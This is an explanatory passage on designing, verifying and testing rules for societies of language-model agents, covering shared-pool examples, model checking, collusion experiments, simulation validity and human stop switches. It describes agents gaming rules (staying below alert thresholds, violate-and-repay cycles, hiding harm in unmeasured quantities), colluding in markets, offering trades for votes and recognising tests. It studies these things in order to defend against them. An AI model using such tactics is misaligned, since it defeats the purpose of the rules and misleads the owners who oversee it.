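Suppose all five members of the pool plan to leave after the next round. If a vote could lift every limit, they could unanimously agree to take all 100 units, leaving nothing for their successors. Entrenching a rule against overuse makes the present members forgo 50 units once, whereas future members could lose 50 units every round if a vote could remove the rule. By contrast, a rule that members speak in alphabetical order protects nobody who is absent, so a simple majority can safely change it.

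The wording of an entrenched rule also affects whether it works when conditions change. "Take no more than 50 units in total" would empty the pool in a drought, whereas "take no more than will grow back" would still work. But whoever estimates the regrowth could loosen the second rule by giving a high figure, so the estimator's role needs protection as well.

Ghoroghi's criterion does not specify whose losses count. In Rehm's shrunken pool, strictly limiting the harvest would starve one member, but relaxing the limit could eventually starve all five. Someone still has to decide how to weigh one certain death now against the risk of several later.

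In Emergence World, the same 70 per cent threshold applied to passing a minor proposal, rewriting the constitution and permanently removing a resident, so no rules were entrenched. One resident, the agent Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

### The case for self-made rules, and the risk of capture

Agents that make their own rules can adapt quickly, and they can also govern a society in which nobody has the authority to impose rules. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) argues that this is the normal situation when agents with different owners meet on the internet. It also cites experiments in which people obeyed rules more when they had made them themselves than when the same rules were imposed from outside. In Ostrom's experiments, groups that could not communicate achieved 37 per cent of the possible yield, while groups that talked repeatedly and set their own sanctions achieved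 97 to 100 per cent. To test whether language-model agents behave similarly, researchers could let one group vote for a rule, impose the same rule on another, and compare how often each group breaks it.

A faction can also gain by taking control of the rules. Under majority voting, three of the pool's five members could pass a law that splits the 50 units among themselves. Each would get 16.7 units instead of 10, and the other two would get nothing. The pool would remain full, so a test that measured only the stock would not detect the problem. In the public-good game, the same majority would lose by exempting itself from contributing, since each of the three would get 1.8 instead of 2. A faction is therefore most dangerous when members are dividing a fixed amount.

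An owner could also gain a majority by registering three agents, or use a few agents that never change their vote to shift the rest, as committed minorities did in the naming game. Another way to influence a vote is to buy votes. Residents of the Grok town made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two such deals across all five towns, and the recipient refunded one of them. Controlling the ballot may be more effective, since Rehm changed the result of a vote by changing only when the removal would take effect, not who voted.

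### Drift and human oversight

Rules can move away from human interests even when no faction forms among the agents. The occupants of Ghoroghi's building have to live with the temperature, but the agents that change the rules represent the grid, the operator and the tenant who signed the lease. An amendment may suit all three and still harm an occupant who is sensitive to heat.

Small changes to the rules can add up without being noticed. Suppose the pool's human owners want 10 units a round left for wildlife, and the agents reduce this by 1 unit in each of ten amendments. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will see minor changes, and would have to compare it with the owners' original instruction to see the reserve disappear.

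To keep people in control, AgentCity divides the work. Agents write the rules for particular tasks as smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain. Software carries out the contracts, and people judge disputes. The contracts form three tiers:

- Foundational contracts, which set the system's purpose and hard limits. Only people can change them.
- Meta-contracts, which set the procedures for making rules.
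- Operational contracts, which the agents write for each task.

The agents decide what work to do but cannot change the standards the system uses to evaluate them. Each agent has an identifiable human owner, who bears the sanctions for what the agent does.

Ruan and Zhang argue that if most owners are reasonable and control their agents, the society will serve human intentions. Without sanctions, the public-good game is a counterexample. Five agents that each faithfully maximise their own owner's payoff contribute nothing, and every owner ends up with 1 instead of 2. The argument therefore depends on both loyal agents and sanctions that penalise owners for harm to others.

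It also depends on people understanding the contracts. Anyone can read a public program, but Rehm's voters read a removal law in full and still treated it differently depending on its preview. People reviewing thousands of contracts could miss far more. Rehm notes that AgentCity reports no completed evaluation, although Ruan and Zhang have registered an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents.

### Institutions for agents across the internet

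In April 2026 Anbang Ruan, one of the designers of AgentCity, proposed a fuller set of institutions for agents that meet across the internet. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must perform four functions:

| Function | What it involves | Examples for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Obtaining and allocating resources | Funding; quality checks on new skills |
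| Goal attainment | Setting and pursuing common goals | A legislature; a constitution with amendment procedures |
| Integration | Holding the members together | Membership rules; appeals |
| Latency | Preserving values over time | Induction of new agents; monitoring for value drift |

Dividing each of the four functions into the same four gives sixteen institutions. Ruan assigns the constitution and the human values it should serve to different institutions, so a lawful amendment can still count as drift from those values. Agents may report rule-breaking and remind one another of norms, but serious cases must go to a person.

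Ruan then used the scheme to assess OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, and the services around it. These include Moltbook, a social network with 770,000 registered agents, about 12 per cent of which were active during one study. Ruan divided the sixteen institutions into 64 functions and looked for them in public documents. At most 19 per cent were present, and none of those coordinated one institution with another. Most of what existed was technical, such as payment systems and identity records, while the institutions for political decisions and for preserving values were the weakest. Ruan recommends building the missing institutions soon, before agents' habits become hard to change.

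The proposal is useful as a checklist because it can reveal missing institutions, such as a means of appeal in a society with an excellent payment system. Ruan presents the scheme as a way of organising the problem and does not claim to have proved that a society needs all sixteen institutions. Another theory of society would produce a different list and percentage. The score measures only whether a function exists, so a legislature would count as present even if one owner controlled most of the votes.

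## Testing a governed society

A society can have a legislature, a monitor and a court of appeal and still produce bad results. Its rules may allow the shared resource pool to collapse, or the agents may find a way round the rules. Rules that work in a simulation may also fail once real agents and owners are involved. Rules that allow a collapse are the easiest of these problems to look for, because the test needs only the rules and a computer.

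### Searching every course of events

Model checking exhaustively searches what a system can do. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it needs a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a property that should always hold. The search either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of actions that breaks it.

Suppose the pool has a fixed quota of 10 units per member, and the property is that the stock never falls below 5. The program starts with 100 units. The five members can take at most 50 in total, so at least 50 remain, and the stock always returns to 100 before the next round. Since the second round starts exactly like the first, the search is complete. This proves that the property holds however long the society runs, which simulating a finite number of rounds could not do.

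This result depends on what the designers put in the model. If a drought can halve the stock before a harvest, the program returns a two-step counterexample in which a drought is followed by five permitted claims that empty the pool. A limit of one tenth of the current stock prevents this, but it doesn't protect the pool from repeated droughts. If members take their full share and a drought strikes every round, the stock before each harvest is 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3 and then 3.1.

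The designers could ban harvesting when the stock is below 20. A permitted harvest then leaves at least 10 units, which grow back to at least 20. The next drought can reduce the stock to 10 at worst, and the ban lets it recover. With at most one drought per round, the pool survives indefinitely.

Searching only the permitted actions is not enough if agents can break the rules. The six rules written earlier limit what a member is permitted to claim, but not what it has the power to claim. In round 1, B could make a valid claim for all 100 units. It would owe 90 and face suspension, but by then the pool could not recover. A search of all possible actions finds this flaw in one step, and the designers could fix it by making any claim above 15 units void.

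### What a coalition can force

Some questions concern what a group of agents can achieve together. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) was designed for them. One such question is: "Do B, C, D and E have a way of acting that eventually brings the stock below 5, whatever A does?" In ATL this becomes

⟨⟨B, C, D, E⟩⟩ F (stock < 5),

where the double brackets contain the coalition and F means "at some point in the future". The table gives the answers for coalitions of different sizes when claims above 15 are void, leaving suspensions and droughts aside.

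| Members taking 15 every round | Stock left in round 1 if the others take nothing | Most that the others can take without shrinking the pool | Can the coalition force a collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 35 | No |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | No |
| 3 | 55 | 5 | No |
| 4 | 40 | Nothing is safe | Yes, in round 3 |

Three greedy members cannot force a collapse, but the other two can be sure of preventing one only if they live on 5 units between them. Suspensions would interrupt the attack by four members, who would lose the power to claim in round 3. The program would then have to check whether the four could still succeed by timing their claims differently.

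*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL to also express the effect of granting or removing an action. In its example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circle of three places, a salon, a patient's room and a warm balcony. They can move the tank only by going in the same direction. One robot can only go left, so their route from the salon to the patient crosses the balcony, where heat could affect the tank.

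Forbidding the other robot to go left would keep the tank off the balcony but leave it stuck in the salon. If the first robot also gains the ability to go right, the robots can reach the patient directly. Designers should therefore check both that a restriction prevents the harm and that the agents can still do their job. Checking a given change takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but deciding whether some change within a fixed size limit would work is NP-complete.

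### Why open societies are too large to search

Jamroga and Dix, in *Do Agents Make Model Checking Explode (Computationally)?*, point out that an ATL check takes time proportional to the size of the model, which usually grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each member of the pool can be in good standing, in debt or suspended, five members have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of standings and fifty have about 7 × 10²³, before the program considers the stock.

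In an open society, the number of agents can also change during a run. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that the general verification problem is then undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. In their proof, the number of agents in a given state serves as a counter, which changes when agents join or leave. With enough counters, a society can imitate a type of machine whose behaviour no program can always predict. They also found one class of open systems that a program can always check, and built a tool for it. Their basic model assumes that all agents follow the same known set of possible behaviours.

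Language models have no such description, but designers can work around this. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify, which treats the language model as a source of unpredictable choices among the actions that the surrounding software allows. A property that passes this check holds whichever of these actions the model selects. However, the check may reject a society because of a combination of actions that its agents would never take. Another system, ProbGuard, uses logs of past behaviour to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Its estimates may become inaccurate when the agents change.

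The running software must also match the model. Suppose 12 units remain and B and C each claim 10 at the same time. If the software checks both claims before delivering either, it approves both and the pool is 8 units short. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) therefore requires software to check and execute an action against the same version of the state, or to check again if the state has changed.

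Many live systems will have to use a less thorough check than a full search. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks each message against fixed conditions as it arrives. This is fast enough for agents negotiating in real time, but it can't show in advance that a series of acceptable messages will never lead to a bad result.

### What counts as a good result

Model checking can show that the pool will survive, but not how agents will behave or whether anyone will be better off. Simulations can help with both if the designers first decide what to measure. The table compares four ways of using the pool over five rounds. Wildlife outside the society needs 10 units a round.

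| Arrangement | Total harvest | Smallest member's share | Final stock | Units left for wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 | 250 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone takes 8 | 200 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Three members share 50 each round | 250 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone takes 10, then 20 in the last round | 300 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The last arrangement has the largest harvest and is the best for the worst-off member, but it destroys the pool. Over ten rounds it would still yield only 300 units, while a steady quota of 10 would yield 500, so the length of the test can determine which rule looks best. The third arrangement looks as good as the first if the designers measure only the total harvest and the final stock.

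No formula can settle how many units of harvest the wildlife is worth, but the designers can set minimum standards before the test, such as a living pool and at least 35 units per member. They can then compare only the rules that meet those standards. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) recommends storing the measures in the same file as the environment, the agents and the simulation software. Storing them together makes it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.

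### Comparing runs with and without each rule

To find out what a rule contributes, researchers can remove it and leave everything else unchanged, a comparison missing from Emergence World. But removing only one rule at a time can mislead when two rules do the same job. Suppose that the pool survives in these shares of runs:

| | With fines | Without fines |
|---|---|---|
| Claims above 15 are void | 95% | 93% |
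| No upper limit on claims | 92% | 30% |

Removing either rule from the full set worsens the result by only 2 or 3 percentage points, so both look nearly useless, but removing both worsens it by 65 points. Researchers therefore need to test combinations of rules, at least when the rules address the same harm. In its pilot runs for the market experiment, *Institutional AI* tested a small set of such combinations to separate the effects of features such as the prominence of fines and the timing of credits.

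A large number of runs can make the evidence from such comparisons seem stronger than it is. In the market experiment, a test that treats all 90 runs in each condition as independent gives a *p*-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the fall in collusion. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if enforcement had no effect. But the runs came from only six pairs of agents, and all runs of a pair share the same models and prompts. If one model happens to respond strongly to fines, it will do so in every run of its pair.

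*Institutional AI* therefore also compares the averages of the six pairs:

| Pair | Mean collusion tier, no rules | With enforcement | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.07 | 0.86 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 1.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT and Gemini | 3.60 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 1.93 | 1.20 |
| Grok and GPT | 2.93 | 1.60 | 1.33 |

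A sign-flip test assumes that enforcement made no difference, so each reduction could just as easily have been an increase of the same size. Six pairs allow 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations of increases and reductions, and only one consists entirely of reductions. A two-sided test also counts the one that consists entirely of increases, so *p* = 2/64, or 0.031.

No result from six pairs can give a smaller two-sided *p*-value, however many times each pair plays, because extra runs make each average more precise but don't add another pair. If the smallest reduction had been an increase of the same size, *p* would have been 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest possible value would be 0.063 with five pairs and 0.002 with ten.

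Even six may be too high a count, because each of the three models appears in three of the pairs. The right sample also depends on the question. A company that plans to deploy only one of these pairs can learn a lot from repeated runs of that pair, but finding out whether enforcement works on language-model agents in general requires more models.

### Looking for ways round the rules

A rule can pass all these tests and still fail later if agents learn to follow its wording while defeating its purpose. *Institutional AI* lists three weaknesses to look for: thresholds that agents can stay just below, states with too little monitoring, and cycles of violation and recovery that leave agents no worse off.

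Violations too small to trigger an alert can add up. Suppose the pool's monitor ignores any excess of up to 2 units, to allow for measurement errors. If all five members take 12 units each round, they empty the pool in the third round without an alert. A limit on the total harvest would catch this.

The market has a similar gap. If two firms split a product's market 77 to 23, the concentration index is just below 0.65, the limit for relief from fines. Under normal competition, the larger firm's share would be about 64 per cent. The firms could therefore partially divide the market and stay within the limit, though the detector might catch them through its other signals.

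Agents can also move the harm to something nobody measures. If the pool's log records only the weight of each catch, members can obey the quota while taking mostly young fish, which reduces future growth. The designers should keep at least one measure that does not affect the penalties, such as the age of the remaining fish. If the penalised behaviour improves while this measure gets worse, the agents may be gaming the rules.

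Under the six rules for the pool, B can repeatedly take 15 units and return the extra 5 before the deadline without ever facing a sanction. But those 5 units are missing when the stock doubles, so the pool starts the next round with 90 units instead of 100, and B's repayment brings it only to 95. Requiring B to return 10 units would make up for the lost growth.

Warnings that carry no fine can create the same problem in the market. Dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round. Suppose the firms divide it for two rounds, receive a warning, and compete normally for six rounds until the warning expires. Each firm would gain 712 per cycle without ever paying a fine. A permanent record of past warnings would let the penalty rise each time. The governance graph has only five standings, so a program could search it exhaustively for profitable cycles if it also tracked profits and the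 time spent in each standing.

Designers can look for less obvious loopholes by giving test agents the rules and rewarding them for causing harm without being penalised. After changing a rule, designers can apply it to old logs to see which past decisions would change. *QuadSentinel* (2025) translates written policies into machine-checkable rules, partly to make such replays possible. A replay doesn't show how agents would have adapted to the new rule, so designers also need fresh runs.

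### How far a simulation carries over

Language-model agents may behave differently in a simulation because they recognise it. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent models the instructions from 576 studies and asked them what each study was testing. They were right in 65.2 per cent of cases. In an earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers, the figure was 50.8 per cent. Games like the shared pool are especially easy to recognise. The models failed to identify the purpose in only 8.8 per cent of their answers about studies of public goods and common resources.

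Recognition matters if it changes behaviour. In one study that the audit repeated, agents chose friends and enemies from a full list of existing relationships, and 60.7 per cent of the resulting groups matched the theory that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Some agents mentioned the theory in their reasoning. When agents had varied profiles and had to infer relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4 per cent. The redesign changed several things at once, so recognition may explain only part of the fall.

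Prompts can also produce the result that a simulation is supposed to discover. In a study of fake news, agents were instructed to show confirmation bias, and removing that instruction reduced the share that believed the news from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent. It is less clear how common such steering is. The audit's language-model judges flagged 50.6 per cent of prompts, but Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 73.1 per cent as neutral and GPT-5.6 Terra only 28.0 per cent. Not every finding disappeared in the repeated studies. Networks in which a few agents have many friends still appeared under the stricter design.

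Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that believable conversations are poor evidence that a simulation can predict a policy's effect. Details such as the wording of a persona, the length of an agent's memory or the order in which agents act can determine which policy appears to work. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that the agents may behave too much alike to represent a real population.

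These critics are mainly concerned with simulations of people. If the real society will also consist of language-model agents, it matters much less whether they resemble humans, because the designers can test the same models they will deploy. But the order of actions and the wording of prompts still matter. Borah's groups sustained the pool as equals but failed after one agent gained the right to choose last.

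The idea that agents merely repeat what they have read also has critics. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues report that every model they asked answered that the naming game had only two players. An agent following the best strategy for two players would stick to its first successful word, which would make it harder for a large group to agree. They also argue that agents following a memorised script towards agreement would not let a committed minority overturn that agreement. These are good reasons to think that interaction shaped the results of that game. They don't rule out memorisation in other games, and Ashery and colleagues suspect that published findings influence how models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal.

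*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that only rigorous empirical testing can settle how useful such simulations are. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) accepts them for exploring hypotheses if the pattern holds across new random seeds, reworded prompts and different models, but not for making precise forecasts. The same standard is suitable for comparing rules. If a quota works better than a rota in every version of the test, the designers have some reason to choose it, even if they cannot predict how many rounds the real pool will last.

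They can also present the pool as something less familiar, such as a shared computing budget with the same numbers, and ask the agents afterwards what they thought the task was for. This only partly solves the problem, because Barrie and Törnberg doubt that relabelling a known game hides its structure. A small trial with real owners and low stakes is therefore still needed before full deployment.

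### A checklist for operation

Testing has to continue after launch, since models, members and conditions change. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes that the software record each critical decision as it makes it, including the rules in force, the proposed action, the agent's authority, the evidence and the reason. The software also refuses a critical action if the agent is working from an outdated version of the rules, so that a new rule isn't lost when one agent hands a task to another.

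The designers must also decide who can stop the society. The formal model in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* has no human override, so proofs about it would not show what happens when a person intervenes. Stopping the society can cause harm if it interrupts a delivery or turns off a building's cooling, so the designers need to test it like any other action.

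| To settle before the launch | Example at the pool |
|---|---|
| What does the log record? | Every claim, refusal, harvest and penalty, with the rule version and the reason |
| Who can check the log? | Each owner holds a copy, and no member can edit past entries |
| What triggers a review of the rules? | The stock opens below 90 twice in a row, a member joins or leaves, or an owner changes an agent's model |
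| What suggests rule gaming? | Repeated claims just below the alert level, or repeated violations followed by repayment |
| Who may pause one agent? | The monitor, for one round, with a right of appeal |
| Who may stop the whole society? | Either of two named people, through a switch that the agents cannot operate or vote away |
| What happens during a stop? | Harvests cease, debts and deadlines freeze, and the log keeps running |
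| Who may restart it? | Both named people, after they have recorded the cause and tested the repair |
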